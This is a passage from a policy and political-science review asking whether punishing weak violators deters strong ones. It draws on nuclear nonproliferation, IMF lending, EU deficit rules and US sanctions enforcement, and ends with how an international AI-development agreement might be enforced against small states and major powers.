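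Miller tested this argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Once the threat had become credible, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had already started, although both faced dangerous neighbours.

This strongly supports the view that states take account of threatened sanctions. It is harder to tell whether they learned from the punishment of others. Andrew Coe explains in a collection of reviews (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019) that the United States could make its threat credible either by passing a law or by imposing sanctions, so a government that had read the law did not need to see another state punished. Miller also measures how much the observer would lose, using such things as trade, aid and American troops on its soil,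 but he does not compare observers who had seen Washington punish a state at little loss to itself with observers who had seen it make a sacrifice to do so.

Pakistan's case shows why that comparison would be useful. The United States cut off aid over Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1979, when the country seemed fairly dispensable. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance, and by 1981 it had resumed the aid. It cut the aid off again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. Other governments could have concluded that Washington cared about nuclear weapons but cared more about Afghanistan, and that the best protection against sanctions was to be useful to the United States.

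Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring the bomb and, after failing, tried to prevent further steps such as testing. Such lesser demands let a sender enforce part of a rule against a state it is unwilling to punish fully. Other states also learn from them that a sufficiently valuable partner can negotiate the terms.

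American officials were once openly selective about who could have nuclear weapons. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller describes how a permissive attitude to allies gave way to a policy that covered friends and enemies alike. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributes this shift in enforcement to the Chinese test of 1964 and the Indian test of 1974, which made officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to several more.

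Coe doubts that exceptions were so dangerous. By the time the stricter policy was in place, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India had all tested or acquired nuclear weapons, and the United States still managed to stop most other states. That should have been much harder if exceptions had badly damaged its credibility. Coe thinks the explanation lies with the Soviet Union. If either superpower had let its friends have the bomb, the other would have done the same, so both did better by jointly denying it to everyone.

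On his account, other states may have complied because both superpowers wanted them to, not because they had inferred anything about American resolve. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that suppliers of nuclear technology began to restrict their exports during the same years. Miller's evidence shows that a sender can spare several major powers and still deter states that depend on it, but it does not show how much of the deterrence came from seeing others punished.

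### Evidence from experiments and military disputes

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what observers see. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people play a repeated entry-deterrence game, related to the chain-store game, for real money. They varied how many potential challengers the defender would face, since a defender who expects more challengers has more reason to fight early.

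In Tingley and Walter's experiment, players generally built reputations and benefited from them, so later challengers must have noticed how the defender had treated earlier ones. Some players didn't respond to the incentives as the model predicted, which Tingley and Walter attribute to differences in what people want and how well they can reason through the game.

The experiment shows that punishing one challenger can deter others when all of them are in a similar position. It varied the number of challengers but not their strength, so it can't show whether defeating a weak challenger would deter a strong one.

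In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what information members of the American public use to judge resolve. The researchers asked participants to compare countries in a dispute, randomly varying the information given about each one. Participants paid close attention to military capabilities and to what each side had at stake, as Press would expect, but they also relied on signals and past actions.

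Observers may therefore consider both a sender's record and its present interests. They might also notice that the record consists entirely of easy cases, but evidence that people care about past actions doesn't show that they discount the easy ones. The officials Press studied had intelligence agencies to help them, while survey participants have only the facts in front of them and may not know that a victory was easy unless the researcher tells them.

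*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, responds to scholars who found little sign that reputation mattered in the records of international crises. It argues that states which take a country's fearsome reputation seriously avoid confronting it, so a crisis begins only when a challenger has already decided to take the risk. Crisis records therefore leave out the states that were deterred, just as a study of burglaries leaves out burglars who avoided houses with dogs.

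A study of military disputes found that states that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. A War on the Rocks article by the same researchers cites similar evidence from other fields. For example, states that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms from them.

This is a serious reply to Press, but it compares standing firm with backing down. Backing down in a confrontation with an equal gives observers different information from declining to sanction a tiny neighbour. The finding supports the claim that weakness invites challenges, but it doesn't imply that a state can make up for weakness towards the strong by being harsh to the weak.

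At least one Russian commentator rejected the idea that his country draws such lessons. War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) quotes Fyodor Lukyanov, the editor of a Russian foreign policy journal, on whether President Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had encouraged President Putin to attack Ukraine. Lukyanov said that the two crises "had nothing to do with one another", and that this kind of reasoning made no sense for "a nuclear superpower". He had no obvious way of knowing what Putin thought, and a Russian would probably be reluctant to suggest that American bombing in Syria could have restrained Russia. But his answer is what one would expect if major powers believe that a sender applies different standards to them.

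### When bystanders fear that they are next

The observers discussed so far want to know whether the sender would punish them for breaking a rule. A state may also fear that a powerful sender will target it whatever it does. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models this fear. The title alludes to Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who regretted keeping silent while the Nazis persecuted one group after another.

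In the model, an attacker faces two possible victims. Only the attacker knows what it would gain by conquering each, but everyone knows which of the two it wants more, and it attacks that one first. The first victim can surrender or fight. If it fights, the other victim, the bystander, can join in. If the bystander stays out, the attacker may attack it later. Resisting together is better for the victims than surrendering, but resisting alone is worse, so the first victim fights only when it expects help.

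Suppose that the attacker's gains are two independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that attacking either victim costs *c*. If the first victim is going to surrender, the attacker will strike as long as the larger gain is greater than *c*, which has a probability of 1 − *c*². Both gains are greater than *c* with probability (1 − *c*)². Once the bystander has seen the first attack, it should put the chance that it is next at

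(1 − *c*)² / (1 − *c*²) = (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*).

The chance is 0.67 if an attack costs 0.2 and 0.25 if it costs 0.6. An attacker that accepts a high cost probably has a special reason to want the first victim, so the bystander can hope that the quarrel doesn't involve it. When the cost is low, the attacker doesn't need a special reason and may well attack the bystander too.

Attacks that require little of the attacker thus spread more fear, which can persuade the bystander to fight. In one numerical example from Che and colleagues, a victim loses 1 from being conquered and 0.4 from fighting. Two victims who fight together are defeated with probability 0.2, so the bystander expects to lose 0.6 by helping (0.4 + 0.2 × 1). It helps if it thinks its chance of being the next victim is greater than 0.6. Their formulas give the following results.

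| Cost of an attack | Chance that the bystander is next if the first victim surrenders | What the bystander does | Probability of a first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | Helps | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | Helps | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | Stays out | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | Stays out | 0.64 |

At a cost of 0.2, the prospect of a joint defence deters every attacker. If the cost rises to 0.3, aggression becomes less attractive in itself, yet attacks become very likely. The bystander now finds it plausible that the first victim is a special case, so the alliance that was preventing attacks breaks up.

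The last two rows assume that the victims settle into the pattern that suits the attacker. At those costs they could also unite successfully if each expected the other to resist. Nobody would then attack, since even a very ambitious attacker would lose by fighting both. Because what victims say to one another can affect which outcome occurs, an early victim has good reason to portray the attack as part of a wider campaign, while the attacker will describe it as a local dispute.

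Bystanders may also deceive themselves. Che and colleagues consider one who takes comfort in believing it is safe, and another who imagines that staying neutral will earn the attacker's goodwill. Both are slower to help than a bystander who reasons correctly. The Melians thought that an attack on them would turn other neutrals against Athens. In this model they might have been right, but only if those neutrals did not let themselves think of Melos as an exception.

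Applying the model to rule enforcement requires an extra step, because its attacker wants conquest regardless of how the victims behave. When a sender punishes a state for breaking a clear rule, states that obey the rule have much less reason to think they are next, because the offence makes the punishment look like an isolated case. States that have broken the rule, or plan to, may still feel threatened and have a motive to help one another. If the rule is vague or the sender invokes it only when convenient, law-abiding states may join them.

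A sender that wants to make examples without uniting observers against it should therefore make compliance safe. Many American threats have failed even though the United States had power and a reputation for using it. Cebul and his co-authors cite a study of 15 prominent American attempts at coercion that found none fully successful. Miller (2019) advises American policymakers to lift sanctions promptly after a bargain and make clear which business is then legal. He also suggests putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes instead of withholding relief until the target has changed its behaviour on many issues.

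Davis and Ma similarly suggest that as sanctions become more common, states and firms may begin to anticipate future ones. Something close to this happens in the model when an attacker gives up little by attacking. A government that often sees sanctions imposed has less reason to treat each new case as exceptional and more reason to look for other markets in advance.

The finding that easy attacks frighten bystanders is compatible with the argument that observers discount easy punishment, because the model assumes that the bystander is as easy to attack as the first victim. The finding therefore applies to a weak state watching the punishment of another weak state, but not to a major power, which would be far harder to attack than the victim.

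Suppose we change the model so that the attacker's losses are 0.1 from attacking a small state and 0.7 from attacking a major power, while its gain is the same from either. Before any attack, the chance that the major power is worth attacking is 0.30. After an attack on the small state, everyone knows that the gain is at least 0.1, and the chance rises to 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33. If the first victim had been another large state, with losses of 0.6 to the attacker, the chance would have risen to 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. If the attacker's gains from the two victims were unrelated, the major power would learn nothing from either attack.

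### A test that would settle the matter

A decisive test would keep the offence and the sender the same, vary how much the sender loses by punishing the first violator and how strong the observers are, and record whether the observers go on to break the same rule. If punishing a weak violator at little loss to the sender can deter strong observers, they should offend less after seeing it. If observers discount punishment that involves little loss, strong observers should be deterred only when the sender has made a sacrifice, while weak observers may be deterred in both cases. If punishment at little loss backfires, strong observers should offend more often after seeing it than after seeing nothing.

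The American sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998 came close to providing such a test. Both countries tested nuclear weapons that May, and American law required sanctions on both. The offence, the country imposing sanctions and the month were the same, but India had a much larger economy. However, few other governments were about to test a bomb, so there was little behaviour that could show what observers had learned. Those governments also saw both punishments, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

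The automatic law removes one source of bias by stopping the sender from picking an easy target. But it also removes most of the sender's choice about whether to punish, so observers lose most of what they could learn about the sender's resolve. A good test should match the sender with violators randomly and leave the sender free to choose how to respond.

This would be fairly easy to test in a laboratory. One player in each game would act as the sender, and the computer would secretly make some senders tough by paying them to punish every violation. Each sender would then face either a weak violator, who takes 1 point to punish, or a strong one, who takes 10. The other players, some of whom would also take 10 points to punish, would see the violator's strength and the sender's decision before choosing whether to break the rule themselves. Senders who spare the violator are just as important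 to the test as those who punish, because punishing a weak violator may do more to prevent a loss of reputation than to build one.

The experiment would have to be large to detect the effect of a punishment that requires little sacrifice from the sender. In the earlier Bayesian example, such a punishment raised the chance that the sender would punish a major power from 31 to 33 per cent, while one that required a large sacrifice raised it to 67 per cent. If the share of strong players who expect punishment followed those figures, the researchers would need about 8,500 strong players in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the smaller rise at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would need fewer than 30 per group to detect the larger one. A modest experiment could therefore show that punishments requiring a large sacrifice change what strong players expect,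 but finding no effect from the others would not rule out a small one.

Outside the laboratory, researchers could look for cases in which chance determines which violator is exposed first, such as a leak or an inspection scheduled by lottery. They would need a list of violations that includes those the sender ignored. They would also need to estimate what each punishment cost the sender, which they could not do from trade figures alone, and to find out what observers at the time thought it cost.

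## Enforcement records that treat small and large offenders differently

When an institution applies one rule to many members, researchers can compare its different responses to similar offences and the members' conduct over the following years. A single crisis doesn't allow this comparison. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union have both treated some members more leniently than others. The US Treasury's sanctions office, by contrast, has given its heaviest penalties to large and well-known offenders, though these are firms rather than states.

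### Shorter suspensions for countries with powerful friends

The IMF lends in instalments to governments in financial trouble. To receive the next instalment, a government has to meet agreed targets, such as a minimum level of foreign currency reserves. If it misses a target, the Fund usually stops paying automatically. The Fund's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, then decides when to resume lending and whether to soften the conditions.

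Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, used monthly data on 53 African countries between 1990 and 2000 to study how long these suspensions lasted. He suspected that powerful members intervened at the Board to help friendly countries. Africa was a hard place to find such favouritism because its countries had little international influence. He measured their ties to the United States by the aid they received, their ties to Britain by membership of the Commonwealth, and their ties to France by membership of the CFA franc zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees. He also compared their UN General Assembly votes with those of the United States and France.

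| Tie to a patron | Length of suspension | Time in good standing before the next suspension |
|---|---|---|
| US aid at the highest level rather than the lowest | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 9 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | No clear effect |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | About 12 months shorter | No clear effect |
| Voting most like France rather than least | At least 7 months shorter | No clear effect |

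Stone used a country's IMF quota to account for its size, and the quota made no difference. A poor country was hard to punish if a powerful state wanted to protect it, so a weak target here means one with neither a patron nor the means to retaliate.

Stone explains the pattern with a model in which the Fund gains the same reputation from punishing any borrower but loses more by punishing an important one, so it can't credibly threaten an important borrower with a long suspension. Ordinary borrowers must meet their original targets before lending resumes, while important ones only have to show some improvement. Because important borrowers have less to fear, they break their loan terms more often, and the Fund suspends them more often but for shorter periods.

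Anyone who only counted suspensions would therefore wrongly conclude that the IMF was toughest on countries friendly with the United States. Counting economic sanctions can mislead in the same way, because a government may sanction a valued partner several times but only ever lightly.

Only the results for American aid clearly support both parts of the model, and they depend heavily on Egypt. The average country in the sample received about $32 million in American aid, while Egypt received around $2 billion a year early in the decade. Countries close to France or Britain also got shorter suspensions, but they did not clearly break their terms more often. Stone accepts that these results are too imprecise to be strong evidence for the theory.

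Stone considers some innocent explanations. If members of the CFA zone had returned to good standing sooner because their policies were sounder, they should also have kept it longer, and they did not. He also found no sign that coups were less likely when a country was in good standing, which weakens the explanation that donors feared cutting off money would bring on a coup. Elected cabinets did survive longer while IMF money was flowing, which gave donors a reason to help governments they liked.

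His results also bear on how weak states behave when they see others punished lightly. Egypt enjoyed what Stone calls virtual immunity from IMF conditions in the early 1990s, yet countries that received no American aid still kept to their terms for longer than Egypt did. In the earlier Bayesian example, sparing a major power also hardly changed a weak state's chance of being punished. But Stone didn't test whether ordinary borrowers became less careful after seeing a favoured one escape punishment. Ordinary borrowers often broke their terms as well. Stone cites a survey by IMF researchers in which 70 per cent of programmes in the 1990s broke down at some point over non-compliance.

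The Fund can also favour a country before it has broken any terms. Breen found that IMF agreements between 1997 and 2006 contained fewer binding conditions when suspending the loan would have hurt banks and exporters in the Fund's most powerful member countries. Records of violations do not show this leniency because they cover only the conditions that the Fund imposed.

Chapman, Fang and colleagues (2015) argue in *Mixed Signals* that the effect of a new IMF loan on a country's borrowing costs depends on why the lenders agreed to it. If their reasons were political, investors may have less faith in the borrower's promises to reform. A country that benefits from favouritism at the IMF may therefore lose some of that benefit when it borrows from investors.

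Stone proposes making the IMF more independent of its leading members, so that they would find it harder to interfere on behalf of their friends. The European Union tried something similar with its budget rules.

### How France and Germany escaped the deficit rules

Countries that use the euro agreed in the 1990s to keep their annual budget deficits at or below 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors their budgets and recommends action, but the member states' finance ministers decide. The ministers therefore judge one another's budgets, and the largest countries have the most votes. A government that persistently ignores their decisions can be fined.

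The first formal action was against small countries. In February 2001 the ministers reprimanded Ireland for tax cuts and spending increases that they thought would fuel inflation. Ireland had a budget surplus of more than 4 per cent of GDP, so it was within the deficit limit, but it had broken the EU's general economic guidelines. It kept its budget despite the reprimand.

A year later the Commission proposed warning both Germany and Portugal that their deficits were getting too close to the limit. The ministers dropped both warnings after the two governments promised to bring their budgets close to balance. Portugal probably benefited from being considered alongside Germany. But its 2001 deficit turned out to have exceeded 4 per cent, and in November 2002 it became the first euro country the ministers formally found to have an excessive deficit. On the figures it reported at the time, Portugal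 immediately got back under 3 per cent, largely with one-off measures such as a tax amnesty.

Germany and France exceeded the limit in 2002 and 2003 and were heading for a third year above it. The Commission asked the ministers to give them formal notice, the last step before sanctions. On 25 November 2003 the ministers instead suspended the proceedings, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. Ireland and Portugal, which had been the first to face action, sided with the large countries. A government that expects to break a rule again has reason to welcome a lenient precedent, even if it was set for a stronger country.

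The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004 but held that it could not make the ministers adopt the Commission's proposals. The member states loosened the rules in 2005. Germany's deficit did not fall below 3 per cent until 2006.

If the decision of November 2003 had destroyed deterrence, smaller countries should have become less careful. Their records are mixed:

- The Netherlands narrowly exceeded the limit in 2003, faced proceedings in 2004 and corrected its deficit that year.
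- Portugal's deficit rose to about 6 per cent of GDP in 2005.
- In February 2005 the ministers gave Greece the formal notice that they had refused to give France and Germany. Greece appeared to comply, and they closed the case in 2007, but revised statistics later showed that its deficit had stayed well above the limit.

Portugal and Greece fit the idea that sparing large offenders encourages small ones, but both cases have other explanations. Portugal had run out of one-off measures, and Greece had been understating its deficits since before 2003. The Dutch government had its own reasons for wanting a low deficit, so its compliance doesn't prove that the threat still worked. The rules were also relaxed in 2005, which makes it hard to compare the years before and after.

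Hungary is a clearer case of a small country responding to pressure. In March 2012 the ministers voted to suspend €495 million of EU development funds because Hungary had not dealt with its deficit. In the same week, the euro countries gave Spain, whose deficit was much larger, an easier deficit target for the year. Hungary adopted further budget measures, and the ministers lifted the suspension in June, before it had taken effect. Hungary's deficit stayed below 3 per cent for the rest of the decade. Hungary evidently did not conclude from Spain's lenient treatment that it could ignore its own penalty.

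### The fines that the EU waived in 2016

After the Greek debt crisis, the EU made it harder for ministers to protect one another. Under rules adopted in 2011, some penalties the Commission recommended would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted them down. Like Stone's remedy, this moved power from the member governments to a more independent body.

In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission could have recommended fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP, or roughly €2 billion for Spain and €350 million for Portugal. It recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. Both countries had been through deep recessions, and the Commission did not want to punish them further. An enforcer free of pressure from other governments may still have its own reasons to be lenient.

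The EU had already extended France's deadline for correcting its deficit three times since 2009. When an interviewer asked Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker in May 2016 why France kept getting leeway, he answered, "because it is France". Fining Portugal two months later would have looked like punishing it for being small. Sparing a major power can thus make it politically harder to punish weak violators, even when punishing them is still easy in practice. There is no proof that this concern decided the matter, and Spain is not a small country.

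Portugal and Spain both cut their deficits after avoiding the fines. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2 per cent of GDP in 2016, and the ministers closed its case the next year. Spain's case ended in 2019. Economic growth made this much easier, so their later compliance is weak evidence on whether leniency works better than punishment.

Under new rules that came into force in April 2024, compliance depends mainly on whether a government keeps to an agreed path for public spending. The rules also allow smaller fines, of up to 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, which the Commission hoped would be easier to impose. Romania had been in the procedure since 2020. In July 2024 the ministers opened proceedings against France, Italy, Belgium, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Malta, so large countries can no longer count on avoiding this first step.

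The later steps still fall mainly on smaller countries, though there are reasons other than size. In July 2025 the ministers found that Romania had not taken effective action. Its deficit was more than 9 per cent of GDP, the highest in the EU, while France's was just under 6 per cent. Romania's new government raised taxes, and the Commission did not push for further penalties that autumn.

In November 2025 the Commission concluded that proceedings were justified against Finland but not against Germany. The rules let governments exceed the deficit limit temporarily to pay for defence, and this allowance covered all of Germany's excess but only part of Finland's. EU ministers opened the case against Finland in January 2026. By then, the EU had not fined any country for an excessive deficit. It had fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 for misreporting their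 statistics.

### Why the US Treasury fines famous firms more

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, punishes companies that break American sanctions. In 2007 Congress let it impose much larger penalties, and its approach then changed sharply. *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019), a commentary by the political scientist Bryan Early for the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this a shift from "fishing" to "whale-hunting". It reports that OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003 and only 7 in 2018, while the average penalty rose from $22,858 to $8,231,676.

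These averages imply that total penalties rose from about $3.5 million to $57.6 million. But with so few actions, one very large case can make up most of a year's total. Early and Preble note that OFAC fined the French bank Société Générale about $53 million in 2018, more than nine-tenths of that year's total. The other six penalties averaged less than $1 million.

Preble and Early argue in *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations* that OFAC deliberately makes examples of prominent companies. It has few staff and can punish only a handful of violators each year, so it needs each case to frighten as many other firms as possible. Fining a famous company attracts more press coverage and does more damage to its reputation. Managers elsewhere remember the case and may worry about being punished too, even if the chance is tiny.

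They tested this on 207 firms that OFAC penalised between 2010 and 2021. A firm counted as more prominent if it was publicly traded, had a well-known brand or appeared in *Fortune* magazine's lists of the largest companies. In their model, the average penalty is $1.2 million for the least prominent domestic firms and $6.2 million for the most prominent. For foreign firms, it rises from $13.7 million to $246 million. The $246 million estimate is based on only six firms, and its margin of error includes zero.

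Large companies may pay more simply because they do more business and so break the rules more often. Preble and Early reply that if size were all that mattered, a famous brand or a stock-market listing should make no difference. But their main models do not account for the number or value of each firm's illegal transactions, even though they say OFAC bases its penalties on that number. A listed company with a famous brand probably handles more transactions than an obscure private one. They also had no access to the cases OFAC closed without a public penalty, and they did not interview officials about their reasoning.

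One of Preble and Early's comparisons is ambiguous. In October 2020, OFAC fined Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, $4.14 million and Generali Global Assistance, a little-known travel services firm, $5.86 million. The Berkshire Hathaway case received far more press coverage. Preble and Early say OFAC treated Berkshire Hathaway more harshly, citing a base penalty per violation that was about four times as high. However, Berkshire Hathaway's fine was about 10 times the value of its illegal transactions (almost $400,000), while Generali's was about 20 times the value of its own (almost $290,000).

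OFAC has also been much gentler with American firms. Between 2003 and 2021, its average penalty was $546,000 for a domestic violator and $81 million for a foreign one. In 2014 it fined Bank of America less than $20 million for hundreds of violations, while the French bank BNP Paribas paid OFAC close to $1 billion. Preble and Early point out that officials do not want to weaken American firms against foreign competitors, and that these firms can lobby and make campaign donations. The firms can also challenge penalties in court, as Exxon did when it persuaded a judge to overturn a $2 million penalty.

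Early and Preble (2021), in *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, describe large foreign banks as perfect targets. Some had committed huge numbers of violations, and they could afford heavy fines and needed access to the American financial system. Such a bank is prominent but weak, because it cannot retaliate and has no comparable influence in Washington. By punishing it, OFAC gets much of the publicity of punishing a powerful company without the risks.

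### Do the fines make other firms more careful?

Two studies suggest that observers respond to OFAC's penalties, whether or not OFAC chooses those penalties to frighten them. Using data from 2003 to 2015, Early and Peterson (2022), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, found that OFAC's enforcement actions reduced American trade with sanctioned countries. Their later study, *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, found a similar pattern in trade by other countries.

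This is the best evidence that OFAC's punishments deter anyone, but a fall in trade doesn't always mean fewer firms are breaking the law. Sanctions usually leave some trade legal, and nervous companies may give that up too. As with the later study, the US government may have been applying other pressure at the same time.

Preble and Early cite this research as evidence that small penalties do not seem to deter other firms. That would count against the simplest way to make examples of weak violators, which is for a sender to punish many minor offenders lightly. Nobody has shown that a fine on a famous firm deters more than an equally large fine on an obscure one. Olson (2026) argues in *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action* that prominent targets produce more deterrence per case, but she acknowledges that Preble and Early did not test whether other firms changed their behaviour.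 Preble and Early inferred the effect from psychological research on how people judge risks.

Heavy penalties hurt the firms that receive them. *Can Trade Sanctions Be Enforced?* (Berkowitz, Lezama and Liu, 2025) studied 77 penalties against 42 listed financial companies. Investors reacted only to the largest quarter, after which the companies lost an average of 2.3 per cent of their market value on top of the fine. When OFAC fined JPMorgan Chase $88 million in 2011, the bank's value fell by more than $4.5 billion. Companies' profit margins also stayed below their competitors' for up to four years after a penalty.

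Berkowitz and colleagues conclude that the penalties are deterrents, but they measured losses to the punished companies, not what other companies did afterwards. Twelve of the 42 companies received more than one penalty. OFAC often takes years to finish an investigation, so some of the later penalties may have been for conduct that came before the first one. Repeat penalties therefore don't necessarily show that punishment failed.

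Changes in how cases begin are also hard to interpret. Early and Preble found that firms had reported themselves in 32 per cent of OFAC's cases under President Obama and 67 per cent during President Trump's first term. Firms may have become more afraid of getting caught. But OFAC was also losing experienced staff and may have been uncovering fewer violations on its own.

### When a firm has a major power behind it

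Companies are easier to deter than major powers because they need dollars, cannot retaliate, and have no vote on the rules. France and Germany, by contrast, helped write the EU's deficit rules and later helped loosen them. The evidence on OFAC is therefore most relevant to states that depend heavily on the country imposing sanctions, rather than to major powers.

A firm becomes more like a state when its government intervenes on its behalf, but the result depends on which government it is. In 2014 President François Hollande of France wrote to President Obama about the penalties facing BNP Paribas. Obama said he did not interfere in prosecutions. The bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay American authorities almost $9 billion, including its OFAC penalty.

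The Chinese telecoms company ZTE had a more powerful protector in the Chinese government. In 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, including about $100 million to OFAC. The next year the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and banned American companies from selling it parts. ZTE had to halt its main operations. President Xi Jinping appealed to President Trump, who publicly ordered the department to help ZTE resume business. The department replaced the ban with a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in reserve and a change of management. ZTE still paid heavily, but China's intervention saved it from a penalty that could have destroyed it.

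## Whether punishing minor violators of an AI agreement could deter a major power

The IMF and the EU were both gentler with members that had powerful friends or large economies. Those enforcing an AI agreement would probably be tempted to do the same, because the United States and China, which lead the field, could each seriously harm anyone who punished them. A small state that broke the agreement would be much easier to punish.

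### No penalties so far

Existing international agreements on AI rely on discussion rather than punishment. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits states to keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy, but leaves them to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. The EU's AI Act carries large fines, but they apply to companies that sell or use AI in Europe, not to foreign governments that develop it.

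In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two governments' statements. The passages promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but don't limit what either country may build.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. China's state news agency was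 vaguer, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* said the leaders had announced no major breakthrough.

None of these accounts includes a penalty. Nobody can make an example of a violator until an agreement exists, so the evidence has to come from proposals for one and from the closest existing policy, the American export controls on AI chips.

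### How the proposals treat weak and strong violators

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train an AI model, roughly a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Members would have to declare and open to inspectors every computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

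A state that stayed outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips, because members would refuse sales to it by default. A member that broke the rules would answer to an Executive Council, which could demand that it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China.

The Council would act only by consensus, even to approve an inspection of a suspicious site, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. But any member with credible evidence that a country, including either of these two, or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the member would have to try measures such as sanctions first. The other members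 would promise not to retaliate.

A small violator would face the United States and China acting together, while either of those two would face the other acting largely alone. The Council could build a long record of punishing small states without giving China any evidence of how the United States would respond to a Chinese violation, or vice versa. The draft acknowledges that penalties can fail even against a much weaker state, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

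In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe different ways to restrain strong and weak actors. They expect superpowers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them decisive control over AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For terrorists and other rogue actors, they would restrict access to advanced chips by tracking the chips and punishing smugglers. In this scheme, punishing smugglers secures the chip supply but has no bearing on whether a superpower fears sabotage.

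*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage between superpowers could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Sabotage is also a poor way to deter others. A government that secretly sabotages a rival's project may stop it at little loss to itself, but observers who don't hear about the sabotage won't be deterred by it. If the government claims responsibility, it invites retaliation.

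Other proposals rely on exclusion. In 2023 Robert Trager and his co-authors suggested that an international organisation should certify whole countries, rather than companies, as meeting safety standards for civilian AI. States that joined would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling those countries chips. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre likewise proposes that countries with advanced chip factories negotiate an agreement and restrict sales of high-end hardware to states that do not sign it. Exclusion works best on a country that needs what the members sell, and worst on one that makes its own chips or controls something the members cannot do without.

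The proposals cover how to catch violators in more detail than who would bear the losses from punishing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways to detect cheating and expressly leaves enforcement aside. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty on superintelligence might hardly need enforcement, because leaders who understood how dangerous an arms race would be to everyone would not want to restart one. If that is right, a major power would comply because it feared the technology, and punishing small states would make little difference to it.

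### Two undeclared clusters

Suppose the countries that sell most of the world's AI chips have signed an agreement with MIRI's limits and act as its enforcers. They discover that a small member state is hosting an undeclared cluster equivalent to 2,000 H100s, worth about $60 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned amount of training, so at the same efficiency this cluster would need about six days.

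The enforcers stop selling chips to the small state. It can still use the chips it already has, so the embargo serves as a warning to other states long before it ends the danger. Two years later, the enforcers find a cluster as large as the small state's in a major power that makes many of the world's chips and refines minerals that chip factories elsewhere need.

The table gives invented but plausible figures for what the enforcers would lose in a year by cutting off each violator.

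| Enforcers' yearly loss | Small state | Major power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales they give up | $0.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Production lost for want of the violator's chips and minerals | None | $60 billion |
| Other retaliation | None | $30 billion |
| Total | $0.2 billion | $100 billion |

The penalty would also hurt the major power less in proportion to its size, because it could keep making its own chips. The enforcers would need wider sanctions to do comparable harm, which would further increase their own losses.

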